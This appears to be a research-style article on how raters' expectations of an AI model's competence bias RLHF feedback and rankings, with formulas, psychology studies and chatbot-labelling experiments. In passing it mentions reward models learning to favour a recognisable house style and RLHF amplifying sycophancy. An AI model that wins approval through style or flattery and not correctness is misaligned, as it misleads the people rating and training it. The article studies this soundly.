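# How raters' expectations of a model's competence bias their feedback

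## How human ratings train AI models, and what can bias them

Developers of AI language models use judgements from people, called raters, both to train a model further and to rank it against its competitors. Before reading an answer, a rater may already believe that the model behind it is very good or very poor, and this expectation may change their judgement. For training, the most worrying result would be false acceptance, which means approving a flawed answer. If a model's strong reputation leads raters to approve mistakes that they would have caught in an answer from an unknown source, then training rewards those mistakes and the rankings overstate how good the model is.

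Psychologists have studied similar biases for about a century, in people's judgments of army cadets, lecturers, magazine articles and cockpit computers. This section first follows a single rating through the training process to show where such a bias would do harm.

### From a rater's click to a changed model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards the outputs that raters prefer. It starts with a model that can already write fluent answers. The developer has the model respond to prompts and shows the answers to a rater. In a pairwise comparison, the rater picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. In a single rating, the rater scores one answer, or just approves or rejects it, as with the thumbs-up button in a chat app. Comparisons remain common, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), because they are simple and fit a standard statistical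 model of choice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists AI feedback and automatic checks of the answer as other sources of labels.

No developer can pay people to read every answer that a model writes during training. So the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict how raters would score new outputs. The usual recipe is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every answer a hidden quality score $r$, and it makes the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depend only on the gap between their scores:

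$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Two answers of equal quality each win half the time. If their scores differ by 1, the better answer wins about 73% of the time, and if they differ by 2, it wins about 88%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change these probabilities.

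To fit the reward model, the developer shows it many pairs in which a rater has already chosen a winner, and adjusts it to make this quantity small:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

The rater's choice alone determines which answer the reward model is trained to score higher. If the model already scores the chosen answer 2 points above the other, the loss is about 0.13 and the scores change little. If it scores the chosen answer 2 points below the other, the loss is about 2.13 and training shifts the scores strongly in the chosen answer's favor.

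In the last stage, the language model generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. People read few of these answers. Some newer methods, the best known being direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model directly from the comparisons, but they generally keep the Bradley-Terry formula.

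*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) spells out the formula's strong assumption that preferences depend only on the prompt and the answer. The formula has no term for the model name the rater sees or for what the rater has heard about the company. Real preferences break the assumption in other ways too. People sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, because different features decide different comparisons. And when raters differ in taste, choices between two answers cannot reveal the mix of tastes behind them. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adds that developers in practice make an even stronger assumption, that one judgement per pair is enough because it doesn't matter which rater judged the pair, or in what framing or context.

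If a rating depends on something besides the text, the fitting procedure can only attribute that influence to the quality score. As *From Approximation to Emergence* explains, the score represents whatever the raters were responding to, and the data don't record what that was. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) makes the same criticism of Bradley-Terry training. The label records which answer won but not which qualities decided it, so an answer that won for being right gets the same label as one that won for sounding right. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that raters may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong, or a longer one because it seems more helpful. Raters' beliefs about a model's competence could affect the score in the same way. If raters favour answers that they recognise as the work of a respected model, the reward model could come to favour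 whatever made those answers recognisable, such as a polished house style.

A developer might not notice errors in the ratings. Wu trained reward models on a public set of comparisons after deliberately swapping the winner and the loser in some of the pairs. With 10% of the labels swapped at random, the smaller reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points. But later training depends on the average score gap between chosen and rejected answers, and that gap halved once about 16% of labels were wrong for the smaller model and 33% for the larger. Swapping the 30% of pairs with the narrowest gaps nearly destroyed this signal, while swapping the 30% with the widest gaps left it largely intact. These errors were artificial, not caused by raters' expectations, but a model's reputation would probably sway raters most when two answers are close. A bias shared by raters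 would also be harder to spot than Wu's errors, because Wu measured accuracy against fixed test labels, whereas in ordinary practice the same kind of rater labels the test pairs too.

### What raters know before they read

The formula leaves out the source of an answer, but the rater usually has some idea of it. Anyone who takes a paid job comparing chatbot answers knows that a machine wrote them. Wu presented the task to participants as "AI response evaluation". Someone who presses thumbs-up inside a chat app also knows whose product it is and, if the app shows the model's name, which version. A contractor who works through an outsourcing firm may know the client, or may guess it from the guidelines or the style of the answers. All of these people have expectations based on what they have read about the product and their experience with earlier versions. Developers can blind raters by withholding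 the model's name, but blinded raters still have opinions about what AI in general can do.

How much raters' opinions of a model can affect their feedback depends on the format. The two answers in a comparison often come from the same model, so a belief about that model applies to both and tends to cancel out. The belief can have more effect when raters score a single answer or compare answers from two models they can tell apart.

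Raters' views of a text may also not be very firm. Wu asked 50 people, recruited online, to choose the better of two AI answers in each of 20 pairs. In four of the 20, the next page showed the answer that the participant had *not* chosen, under a heading that said they had selected it as the better one, and asked for reasons. Participants failed to object in 91% of these cases. One of them had picked a sensible answer about why people call Lucifer the morning star. When shown the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, this person praised it as "specific and accurate". The 91% probably overstates how often people missed the swap, since Wu counted a detection only when a participant explicitly said that the answer was the wrong one, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the trick. The experiment also concerns memory of a choice already made, which is different from an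 expectation about a model.

### Biases that could carry a belief into a rating

The halo effect is the tendency to let an overall impression, or one good trait, raise judgements of unrelated traits. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named it in 1920, after studying how army officers rated their men. Walter Bingham and Max Freyd reproduce some of his figures in their textbook *Procedures in employment psychology*. One judge rated 137 aviation cadets, and his scores for intelligence correlated at 0.58 with his scores for leadership, 0.64 with character and 0.51 with physique (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Intelligence and physique are probably not so closely related. When eight judges rated the same men, their ratings of general ability as an officer correlated at 0.67 on average with their ratings of flying ability, a very specialised skill.

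Nisbett and Wilson pointed out in *The Halo Effect* (1977) that correlations like these cannot prove a halo, because people with pleasant personalities may really be better looking on average. To rule that out, they kept the person the same and changed only the impression he gave. They showed each of 118 students one of two seven-minute interviews with a Belgian lecturer. In one he was warm and welcomed discussion, and in the other he was cold and said he set weekly quizzes because he could not trust students to do the reading. The students then rated his appearance, mannerisms and accent. Most of those who saw the warm version found his looks appealing, while most of those who saw the cold version found them irritating. His accent irritated about half of those who saw the warm version and the overwhelming majority of those who saw the cold one. Another 34 students watched the interviews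 without sound and rated his looks and mannerisms almost the same in both, so visible differences, such as smiling more in one version, do not explain the result.

Most of the students whom Nisbett and Wilson asked denied that their liking for the man had affected their other ratings. Students who had seen the cold version even got the direction of the effect backwards, and reported that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. This is a problem for any plan that relies on raters to notice and correct their own bias.

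Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1974 experiment by David Landy and Harold Sigall that is closer to rating an AI model's answers than judging a lecturer's accent is. Male students gave an essay substantially higher marks when they thought an attractive woman had written it than when they thought an unattractive one had, and the effect was especially pronounced when the essay was poor. A similar pattern in AI feedback would be worrying, because flawed answers are the ones raters most need to judge on their merits. *When You're Hot, You're Hot!* found that students rated a lecturer a more effective teacher when advance information had led them to think of him as warm. Telling them that he was a professor of social psychology, or of physical education, made no difference, so labels don't always affect ratings.

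Research on source credibility, the expertise and trustworthiness that an audience sees in a message's supposed sender, deals with labels directly. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale students identical articles on four disputed questions and varied the source named at the end. Some students read an article on whether an atomic-powered submarine could yet be built as the work of the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, and others read it as the work of the Soviet newspaper Pravda. A few days earlier, 93.7% of the class had called Oppenheimer trustworthy, and 1.3% had said the same of Pravda. The main analysis covered 61 students who read four articles each. Opinion moved towards the article's position in a net 23.0% of cases under a trusted name and 6.6% under a distrusted one.

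The name changed how far the students accepted the material but had little effect on what they learned from it. They answered 84.0% and 81.5% of quiz questions correctly in the two conditions. Hovland and Weiss also asked them whether the facts in each article justified its conclusion, which is about as close as the experiment comes to rating an answer. Among students who already shared the article's view, 71.7% said yes under a trusted name and 51.2% under a distrusted one. Among the other students, 50.0% and 36.7% said yes.

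The experiment is an imperfect guide to how raters judge models. The effect varied widely between articles. It was 36.0% against zero for the submarine article, but slightly reversed for one on the future of cinemas. Students in 1951 presumably distrusted Pravda more for dishonesty than for incompetence. No group read the articles without a named source, so the experiment cannot show whether a trusted name raises acceptance or a distrusted one lowers it. Hovland and Weiss leaned towards the second explanation, but a famous model's name would lead raters to accept its mistakes only if the first is true. The gap vanished within four weeks, apparently because students stopped connecting the content with its source, but raters give their feedback while they still remember which model they are rating.

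Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without giving due weight to evidence against it. *Automation*, Skitka's report on research for NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students in a simple flight simulator. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered the red zone or the plane passed a marker. Half had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this group that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and the map never did. The aid gave no alert for six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 41% of those six events, compared with 3% for students who had only the instruments. On six other occasions, the instruments plainly contradicted the aid's recommendation, and students followed the recommendation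 about 65% of the time.

Students who believed more strongly that the aid made them accurate also made more errors of both kinds. This is consistent with expectation driving the errors, but Skitka collected these beliefs after the flights, and people who never noticed a mistake would naturally think well of the aid. In a second experiment, Skitka compared students flying alone with two-person crews and found no significant difference in either kind of error.

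Trained pilots also trusted automation too much. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly simulated routes on which the automation sometimes failed. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that nearly all of them shut down an engine after a false fire warning. The researchers had reminded them beforehand that the cockpit offered five other signs of an engine fire, and the pilots said afterwards that the warning alone was not enough to justify a shutdown. Mosier and colleagues add that pilots were likely to "remember" cues that they had expected to see but that were never there. Raters have more time than pilots and are not flying a plane, so the cockpit figures cannot be assumed to apply to them. More recent experiments have people review wrong AI answers directly.

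Confirmation bias means seeking and favouring evidence that supports what one already believes. In the classic demonstration, published in 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed a rule and let them test other triples to work out what it was. People who suspected a rule such as "goes up by twos" mostly tried triples that fitted it, and so failed to discover that any increasing numbers would do. The students in the Hovland and Weiss study favoured evidence in this way, finding the same facts more convincing when they already agreed with the conclusion. For raters, the way they seek evidence may matter more, because nobody checks every line of a long proof or program. A rater who expects an answer to be right may check a few steps, find them sound and stop, even though they would have kept looking if the answer had come from a weaker model.

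### When an expectation is justified

Some of this reliance is reasonable. If a model has answered ninety of the last hundred tax questions correctly, it will probably get the next one right too, and a rater who cannot check the answer would judge it less accurately by ignoring that record. The students in Skitka's study who had a fallible aid responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events on average, compared with 83.68 for those without one.

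A rater's expectation is biased if the model's record does not support it, if the rater gives it too much weight relative to other evidence, or if it distorts how the rater reads the answer. Otherwise it is justified. By this standard, Skitka's students were biased whenever they followed the aid over the gauges, because the aid was right 94% of the time and they knew the gauges were always right.

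Even a justified expectation, however, can make ratings less useful for training. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 90 of them correct. One rater trusts the model and approves everything. A second rater ignores the model's reputation and checks each answer, but misjudges 15% of both the correct and the wrong ones. The first rater's labels are more accurate, at 90% versus 85%. But they are the same for every answer, so a reward model can't learn from them how good answers differ from bad ones. It can learn something about this from the second rater's labels, which reject eight or nine of the ten wrong answers.

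A third rater makes the same checks as the second and combines the results with the model's record, as probability theory recommends. On average, the checks flag 22 of the 100 answers, of which 13.5 are correct and 8.5 are wrong, so a flagged answer is still about 61% likely to be correct. If the question is only whether an answer is correct, the third rater's best reply is therefore always yes, even when the check found a real error. This rater approves every wrong answer despite reasoning without bias.

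The rating now partly reflects the model's reputation, but training needs evidence about this particular output. The developer probably knows the model's track record better than the rater does and can take it into account later, but nobody can recover the result of the rater's check if the rater approves every answer. A graded score would preserve more of that result, since the third rater would be about 98% confident in an unflagged answer and 61% confident in a flagged one. An approve-or-reject button records both as approvals.

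If raters score a famous model higher than an obscure one, the model's reputation may have biased them, or its answers may be better. Ordinary rating data can't separate these explanations, and Nisbett and Wilson raised the same difficulty about correlated ratings. To separate them, an experimenter has to show people the same answer under different labels and know independently whether that answer is right.

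## Mathematical models of how a belief about competence enters a rating

Even a rater who reasons perfectly would rate the same answer differently under different model labels. A simple statistical formula gives the size of the difference, which depends on how hard the answer is to judge and how sure the rater is about the model's competence.

### A rater who cannot fully check the answer

Suppose that every answer has a true quality on a scale from 0 to 10. Reading the answer gives the rater an impression of its quality, which is right on average but sometimes too high and sometimes too low. The rater also believes that the model's answers have a certain average quality and vary around it by a certain amount. If the rater's errors and the model's variation both follow bell curves, the best estimate of the answer's quality is a weighted average:

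$$\text{rating} = (1-w) \times \text{observed quality} + w \times \text{expected quality}$$

$$w = \frac{\text{noise variance}}{\text{noise variance} + \text{prior variance}}$$

Observed quality is the rater's impression of the answer. The noise variance measures how unreliable that impression is, and the prior variance measures how much the rater thinks the model's answers vary in quality. A variance is the square of the standard deviation (SD), which is roughly the typical distance from the average. The weight $w$ on the rater's expectation is close to 1 if the rater can hardly judge the answer and close to 0 if they can check everything.

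Labour economists use the same formula. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, analysed employers who see a job applicant's test score and also know the average skill of the applicant's group. The less reliable the test, the more the employer's estimate depends on the group average. For a rater, the group is all the answers from one model, and the test is the rater's reading of a particular answer.

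The following numbers are only an illustration. A flawed answer is worth 4 out of 10, and the rater's impression of it is also 4. The prior SD is 1. If the answer is hard to judge, with a noise SD of 2, then $w = 4/(4+1) = 0.8$. If it is easy to judge, with a noise SD of 0.5, then $w = 0.25/(0.25+1) = 0.2$. The flawed answer gets these ratings:

| | Rater expects 8 | Rater expects 5 |
|---|---|---|
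| Hard to judge ($w = 0.8$) | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| Easy to judge ($w = 0.2$) | 4.8 | 4.2 |

The same difference in reputation changes the rating by 2.4 points when the answer is hard to judge and by 0.6 points when it is easy to judge.

The effect can be larger if the rater only has an approve button. Suppose they press it whenever their estimate is 6 or more. On the hard-to-judge answer, the rater who expects 8 would approve even if their impression was 0, because $0.8 \times 8$ is already 6.4. The rater who expects 5 would reject it unless their impression was a perfect 10. Over many readings, the trusting rater approves this flawed answer practically every time and the sceptical rater about once in 700. A rater with no expectations, who went by impressions alone, would approve it 16% of the time. The sceptical rater would also reject about 93% of sound answers worth 7. If the trusting rater could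 reduce their noise SD to 0.5, they would approve the flawed answer only about once in 700 readings, even though they still expected 8.

These raters are behaving rationally. If a model's answers average 8, the trusting rater's estimates are right on average. But the rater overrates answers worth less than 8 and underrates answers worth more, giving an answer worth 4 a rating of 7.2 and an answer worth 10 a rating of 8.4. Aigner and Cain derive the same pattern for an employer who estimates workers' skill in this way. The employer underestimates the most able members of a group and overestimates the least able, even while paying the group as a whole what its work is worth. An employer may be content with that, but it is a problem for a developer who wants to train mistakes out of a model, because the worst answers receive the largest overestimates.

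Expectations can also be wrong. Aigner and Cain doubted that mistaken beliefs about groups would last long in a competitive market, because employers who overpaid one group would lose money to those who did not. Raters face much weaker pressure to correct their beliefs. A rater who approves a flawed answer usually never finds out, and loses nothing by approving it.

The rating depends on how certain the rater is about the model's quality, as well as on how good they think it is. If the rater in the example thought the model's answers varied more, with a prior SD of 2, $w$ would fall from 0.8 to 0.5 and the flawed answer would get 6 rather than 7.2. A long record of good answers can therefore affect ratings both by raising the quality the rater expects and by making them surer of it.

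The formula is probably too simple in at least three respects. One is that it fixes the noise in advance, whereas raters choose how carefully to check and may check less when they trust a model. If the trusting rater skims (noise SD 2) and the sceptical rater reads closely (noise SD 0.5), they rate the flawed answer 7.2 and 4.2. If the trusting rater also read closely, their rating would fall to 4.8, which would remove most of the gap.

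It also treats the rater's impression as independent of the expectation. A rater who interprets an ambiguous sentence charitably because they believe the model is good counts that expectation twice, first in the impression and again when forming the estimate.

The third simplification is that the rater's expectations follow a bell curve. A rater who expects 8 with a prior SD of 1 thinks that an answer as bad as 4 should turn up about once in 30,000. Most people who have used a language model expect failures far more often than that. Suppose the rater instead thinks that 90% of answers are sound and average 8, while 10% are flawed and average 4, with an SD of 1 in each group. A rater whose impression is 4 now suspects that the answer is one of the flawed ones. The best estimate of its quality is 6.1 if the answer is hard to judge and 4.0 if it is easy. A rater who knows that good models sometimes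 fail badly is therefore well protected from bias when an answer is easy to judge, but much less so when it is hard.

### What changes in a comparison

A pairwise comparison removes part of the problem. Suppose a rater expects a model to score 8, and the model writes two hard-to-judge answers, one worth 8 and one worth 4. The rater estimates them at 8 and 7.2, which keeps them in the right order but shrinks the gap from 4 points to 0.8. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the probability of choosing the better answer falls from 0.98 to 0.69. If the rater had expected 5, the estimates would have been 5.6 and 4.8, and the gap would still have been 0.8.

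The remaining effect is the shrinking, and the harm it does depends on how the rater chooses. The fall to 0.69 assumes that a one-point gap between estimates sways the rater as much as a one-point gap in quality did before. A rater who always picked the answer with the higher estimate would be unaffected, because shrinking both estimates towards the same number can't change which is higher. In the first case, the reward model learns a gap a fifth as large as the true one, so training still pushes the language model in the right direction, but weakly.

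Comparisons between different models are much more vulnerable to this bias. Suppose a rater expects 8 from a trusted model and 5 from a distrusted one. The trusted model gives a flawed answer worth 4, and the distrusted model gives a sound answer worth 7. If the answers are hard to judge, the rater scores the flawed one 7.2 and the sound one 5.4. The Bradley-Terry probability that the flawed answer wins is 86%, compared with 5% for a rater who judges by true quality alone. If the answers are easy to judge, the rater scores the flawed one 4.8 and the sound one 6.6, and the flawed answer wins only 14% of the time.

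The order reverses whenever the reputation gap, multiplied by $w/(1-w)$, exceeds the quality gap. That multiplier is 4 in the hard case, so each extra point of reputation offsets four points of real quality. In the easy case it is one quarter. Public rankings that compare named models would be vulnerable to this reversal, as would training data that mixes answers from models the raters can recognise.

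A reward model trained on such comparisons would probably learn the same error. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) mathematically analyses a related bias, raters' preference for answers that agree with the views in the user's prompt. It considers pairs in which only one answer agrees, and measures how strongly raters favour that answer on average. With unlimited data and a flexible enough reward model, the kind of answer that raters favour on average also gets the higher average reward. For less flexible reward models, this still holds if the raters' average preference is larger than the model's average error on those pairs. The same argument should apply to pairs with one answer from a trusted model and one from a distrusted model, if the text contains something the reward model can use to distinguish them.

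Hiring more raters would not fix this. Averaging many ratings cancels individual misreadings, but if all the raters expect 8, their average for the flawed answer settles at 7.2 rather than 4. When two judges in a row confirm a preference label, the label may be right, or both judges may share a bias towards longer answers, the answer shown first, or a particular family of models. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking such labels, therefore estimates the chance of a shared bias alongside the chance that the label is correct. *Calibrating "Cheap Signals" in Peer Review without a Prior* (2023) similarly notes that when reviewers can tell little about an academic paper, their average rating ends up close to what they expected beforehand, and their ratings correlate only weakly with one another.

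A developer who knew both the expectation and $w$ could reverse the formula to recover the rater's original impression. For a rating of 7.2 from a rater who expects 8, that impression is $(7.2 - 0.8 \times 8)/0.2 = 4$. In practice the developer knows neither number, although some methods try to infer raters' beliefs. Reversing the formula also magnifies small errors in the rating. If the rater rounds 7.2 down to 7, the result is 3 instead of 4.

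### Do people weigh evidence this way?

Experiments on perception suggest that people do something like this. Habermann and Büchel (2025), in *Controllability changes pain perception by increasing the precision of expectations*, applied painful heat to people's forearms and asked them to rate it from 0 to 100. Participants sometimes knew how strong the heat would be. When they didn't, the best guess was somewhere in the middle. Among 59 people tested in a brain scanner, ratings moved towards the middle when the strength was a surprise. Mild heat averaged 18.5, compared with 12.2 when participants knew what was coming, and strong heat averaged 65.6, compared with 67.2. Statistical models that combined expectation with sensation fitted the ratings better than models that left expectation out. The fitted weight on sensation averaged 0.74, leaving about a quarter for expectation. In a separate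 group of 54 people, however, the shift was smaller for mild heat and absent for strong heat.

Using expectations can make people more accurate. In *Fluctuations in arousal reflect latent state transitions that facilitate behavioural optimization*, participants reproduced colours they had seen. Their errors were smaller in a task where earlier experience helped predict the next colour than in one where the colours were random.

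But people don't get the weights exactly right. *Temporal stability of Bayesian belief updating in perceptual decision-making* compared how much participants relied on what they saw with the ideal amount. They relied on it more when their prior information was vague and less when what they saw was unreliable, in line with the formula. But in three of the four conditions, the typical weight differed significantly from the ideal. So the formula seems to predict the direction of people's adjustments reasonably well but their size poorly.

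Judging heat or colour is also very different from judging a legal argument or a computer program. A person feels heat directly, but a rater may need an hour of work to find out whether a program is correct. This probably makes raters' impressions noisier and gives their expectations more influence, but these experiments can't provide a value of $w$ for raters of AI answers.

### Beliefs about what an agent can carry out

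*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a rater who may see the behaviour clearly but has to guess what will follow from it, whereas the raters discussed so far have trouble judging what is in front of them. The theory covers agents, which are systems that take a series of actions, such as a robot or a self-driving car. The rater compares stretches of behaviour, and whether a move is wise often depends on how well the agent will handle what comes next.

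Earlier theories of such comparisons did not account for different opinions about the agent's ability. Under the partial-return model, which *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes as the usual assumption, people tend to prefer the stretch of behaviour with the larger total reward and ignore everything that happens afterwards. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposed the regret model instead, in which people prefer the behaviour that falls least short of the best possible decisions. This model takes the future into account, but as if the agent would act optimally from then on.

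Dandekar and colleagues replace that optimal agent with the agent that the rater believes in. For a choice between actions $a$ and $b$ in situation $s$, the idea can take the same logistic form as the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(\hat{Q}(s,a) - \hat{Q}(s,b)\big)$$

Here $\hat{Q}(s,a)$ is the total reward the rater expects if the agent takes action $a$ and then performs as well as the rater believes it can. Two raters who want the same thing can therefore give opposite answers if they disagree about the agent's competence.

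Their example is a choice between a road along a cliff and a safer road. A rater who thinks the agent drives perfectly will prefer the cliff road if it is quicker, while one who thinks the agent might slip will prefer the safer road. Suppose, for illustration, that the safer road is worth 6, the cliff road is worth 10 if the agent stays on it, and a fall is worth −90. If the rater believes the agent never slips, they value the cliff road at 10 and choose it 98% of the time. If they believe it falls on one trip in ten, they value the cliff road at $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 90 = 0$ and almost never choose it. The rater's preference switches when they believe the chance of falling is 4%, where the two roads have equal value.

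Either belief is harmful if it is wrong. If the car falls on one trip in ten, a rater who thinks it flawless trains it to take a road worth 0 instead of one worth 6. If the car never falls, a rater who expects falls trains it to take the road worth 6 instead of one worth 10.

Dandekar and colleagues prove a limit on this harm. If the rater's beliefs about value differ from the ideal beliefs by at most $\delta$, the trained agent loses at most

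$$\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

in return, which is the total reward it collects over time. The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The reasoning is easiest to follow when the rater misjudges only one of the available actions. If they overvalue it by $\delta$, they will prefer it to a better action only when it is worse by less than $\delta$. So a mistaken preference costs at most $\delta$ at each decision. With discounting, the worst case adds up to $\delta + \gamma\delta + \gamma^2\delta + \dots$, which equals $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. The rater who wrongly thought the car flawless overvalued the cliff road by 10 and lost 6 on that decision, which is within the limit.

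The limit is loose for long tasks. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the agent could lose up to ten times the rater's error, and with $\gamma = 0.99$ up to a hundred times. The argument assumes that the agent learns the rater's preferences faithfully and, in its simplest form, that the rater always prefers the action they value more. Extensions of the theorem allow for noisy choices and more than one error.

A more demanding assumption is that the ideal beliefs equal the true values of the policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions) that results from training on them. The rater should therefore have the fully trained agent in mind. A rater who marks down the cliff road after watching a half-trained car slip is right about that car but may be wrong about the fully trained one. The trained car's ability also depends partly on the ratings, so the rater has to predict something their own ratings help determine.

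Dandekar and colleagues tested the theory by simulation in a gridworld, a grid of squares that an agent crosses one move at a time. They varied how noisy the agent's actions were and how noisy the simulated rater believed them to be. Results were often worse when the rater assumed a flawless agent than when the rater knew the true noise level. But when the true noise level was 0.1, a rater who believed the agent was flawless produced a return of 3.11, compared with 1.47 for a rater with the correct belief. This result probably comes from some imperfection in training or from chance, because correct beliefs would do at least as well if training always gave the agent the actions that the rater valued most. Still, it suggests that correcting a rater's beliefs may not improve every agent.

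They also ran an experiment with people. They recruited 259 participants and analysed 46 in each of three groups. Before giving preferences about an agent's driving, one group watched a video of it driving safely, another watched it crash, and a control group saw neither video. The preferences of the two groups that had seen a video differed significantly ($p = 0.015$, meaning a difference at least this large would arise about 1.5% of the time if the videos had no effect). The effect size, Cliff's delta, was 0.31. Ignoring ties, this means a random person from the higher-scoring group would score higher than a random person from the other group about 65% of the time. So a short video can change the preferences people give, but the two groups still overlapped a great deal.

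Neither group differed significantly from the control group, so the experiment can't show whether the safe video made people more trusting, the crash made them more wary, or both. The groups may have been too small. If each video had produced half of the total effect, a comparison with 46 people per group would have detected that half only about one time in four.

A bigger concern is that the analysis covers 138 of the 259 people recruited, and uses only answers that they gave with high confidence. If the crash video made some people unsure of their preferences, the analysis would have excluded their answers, and the remaining groups might differ for that reason. The crash may also have made people more cautious about driving in general, whatever they thought of this agent.

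Even if the result is solid, it concerns a different problem from overlooking errors. Suppose a coding agent proposes two ways to move a company's database, one in a single step overnight and the other in stages with a backup after each. A rater who trusts the agent may prefer the quick plan without overlooking any of the risks in either. If the agent is as good as the rater thinks, that preference is correct. Under this theory, raters do better when they have an accurate picture of the agent, perhaps from seeing representative examples of its behaviour.

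Under Dandekar and colleagues' model, a rater's opinion of the agent's abilities shouldn't affect their rating of a finished answer to a tax question, because the agent has nothing left to carry out. That opinion can still matter when the rater is unsure whether the calculations are right, and even an accurate opinion can then lead them to overrate a flawed answer.

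## Experiments that change what people are told about the source

If experimenters show people the same output but randomly vary how they describe its source, any reliable difference in ratings must come from the descriptions. The driving study in the previous section used videos to change expectations, but most experiments use a written description or a short label. Labelling a model as stronger or newer usually makes people think better of it, and people often favour text labelled as written by a person over text labelled as written by an AI.

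### Overselling and underselling a chatbot

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, gave 162 people in the United States one of six chatbots to work with. Three were OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5) and three were Anthropic models (Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4). Each person first read a page introducing their chatbot, with a model name, release year, scores for reasoning, speed and creativity, and a comparison with other models from the same company. The page described the correct model for 54 people. For the other 108 it described the wrong one, overselling the chatbot to half of them and underselling it to the rest. Someone about to use GPT-3.5, for example, might read that it was GPT-5, or the other way round.

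Everyone then did three tasks with the chatbot. They tried to recreate a target image, wrote a message applying for a sales job, and made up funny phrases from sets of letters, such as "Cats Request Tuna Weekends" for CRTW. Before and after the session, they filled in one questionnaire on how useful and easy to use the chatbot was and another on how intelligent it seemed. These were the average ratings before use:

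| What the page did | Useful and easy to use (1–5) | Intelligent (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Oversold the model | 4.21 | 5.46 |
| Described it accurately | 4.05 | 5.33 |
| Undersold it | 3.96 | 4.79 |

The oversold and undersold groups' ratings differed by 0.43 standard deviations on usefulness ($p = 0.029$) and 0.66 on intelligence ($p = 0.0009$). The difference on intelligence means that if you picked one person at random from each group, the person from the oversold group would give their chatbot the higher intelligence rating about 68% of the time.

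Most of the difference in perceived intelligence came from underselling. The undersold group's average was 0.54 points below the accurate group's, while the oversold group's was only 0.13 points above it, which could easily be chance. The design was symmetrical, so describing the model as weak seems to have lowered expectations more than describing it as strong raised them. Hovland and Weiss suspected a similar asymmetry in the effect of the names on their articles. Because overselling raised ratings so little, these figures are weak evidence that a strong reputation leads to false acceptance.

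One sentence in Morabito and colleagues' description of the procedure places the first questionnaires before the introductory page. If that were the real order, the page could not have affected the answers. The sentence is probably a mistake, because they treat the answers as a result of the page everywhere else, and chance would rarely produce a difference as large as the one in perceived intelligence.

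#### What happened after use

After the three tasks, the oversold group thought less of their chatbots than before and the undersold group thought more of theirs. Morabito and colleagues conclude that the gap narrowed but did not close. The narrowing is clear, but the evidence that a gap remained is weak. The paper reports how much each group's ratings changed but not the groups' average ratings after use, and the tests in its appendix compare the groups only before use.

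They also found that the more the page had undersold a model, the more its ratings rose. This would have happened even if the gap had closed completely, because people who start with a lower opinion have further to rise to reach the same final rating. However, the oversold group had weaker chatbots on average, since no page could oversell the best model in a family. If that group still rated its chatbots higher at the end, the page's lasting effect was probably larger than the remaining gap.

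GPT-5 scored every submission against a set of criteria, and people whose actual model was better produced better work (regression coefficient 0.44, $p = 0.0006$). The page had no significant effect on quality (0.14, $p = 0.28$), but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.11 to 0.38, so a modest effect remains possible.

The page did seem to change how people worked on the funny phrases. The oversold group sent more but shorter messages and tended to give orders. The undersold group wrote longer messages that built on the chatbot's suggestions. The phrases the oversold group handed in were also closer to the chatbot's own wording. Their average similarity was 0.32, on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with 0.17 for the undersold group and 0.15 for the accurate group.

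This copying is the experiment's closest measure of acceptance, and overselling affected it even when compared with an accurate description. But a funny phrase has no right answer, so copying one isn't the same as approving an error. The oversold group also had weaker chatbots, which may have affected how much people copied.

Morabito and colleagues then examined what predicted changes in people's opinions of the chatbot. Opinions rose among people who said it had met or exceeded their expectations (standardised coefficients of 0.47 for usefulness and 0.50 for intelligence) and among people who had become more confident in their own ability to do the tasks with it (0.47 and 0.36). The quality of their work did not significantly predict either change (−0.01 and 0.11).

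Part of this result may come from the measurements. Asking whether a chatbot met expectations is close to asking whether one's opinion of it went up, although Morabito and colleagues point out that they asked the two questions at different times and on different scales. The quality scores were also noisy. GPT-5's scores correlated at only 0.30 with the average scores of human judges, who agreed with each other about as weakly. This noise would hide much of any real relation between the quality of a chatbot's work and people's opinions of it.

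#### From opinions of a model to ratings of its answers

Morabito and colleagues made six comparisons between groups before use, but the published p-values are not adjusted for this. The standard Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below about 0.008 for each comparison. The p-value for the oversold–undersold difference in perceived intelligence is well below that threshold, but the one for usefulness is not. They argue that the same pattern appears on both questionnaires, which is a reasonable defence, though the same people filled in both.

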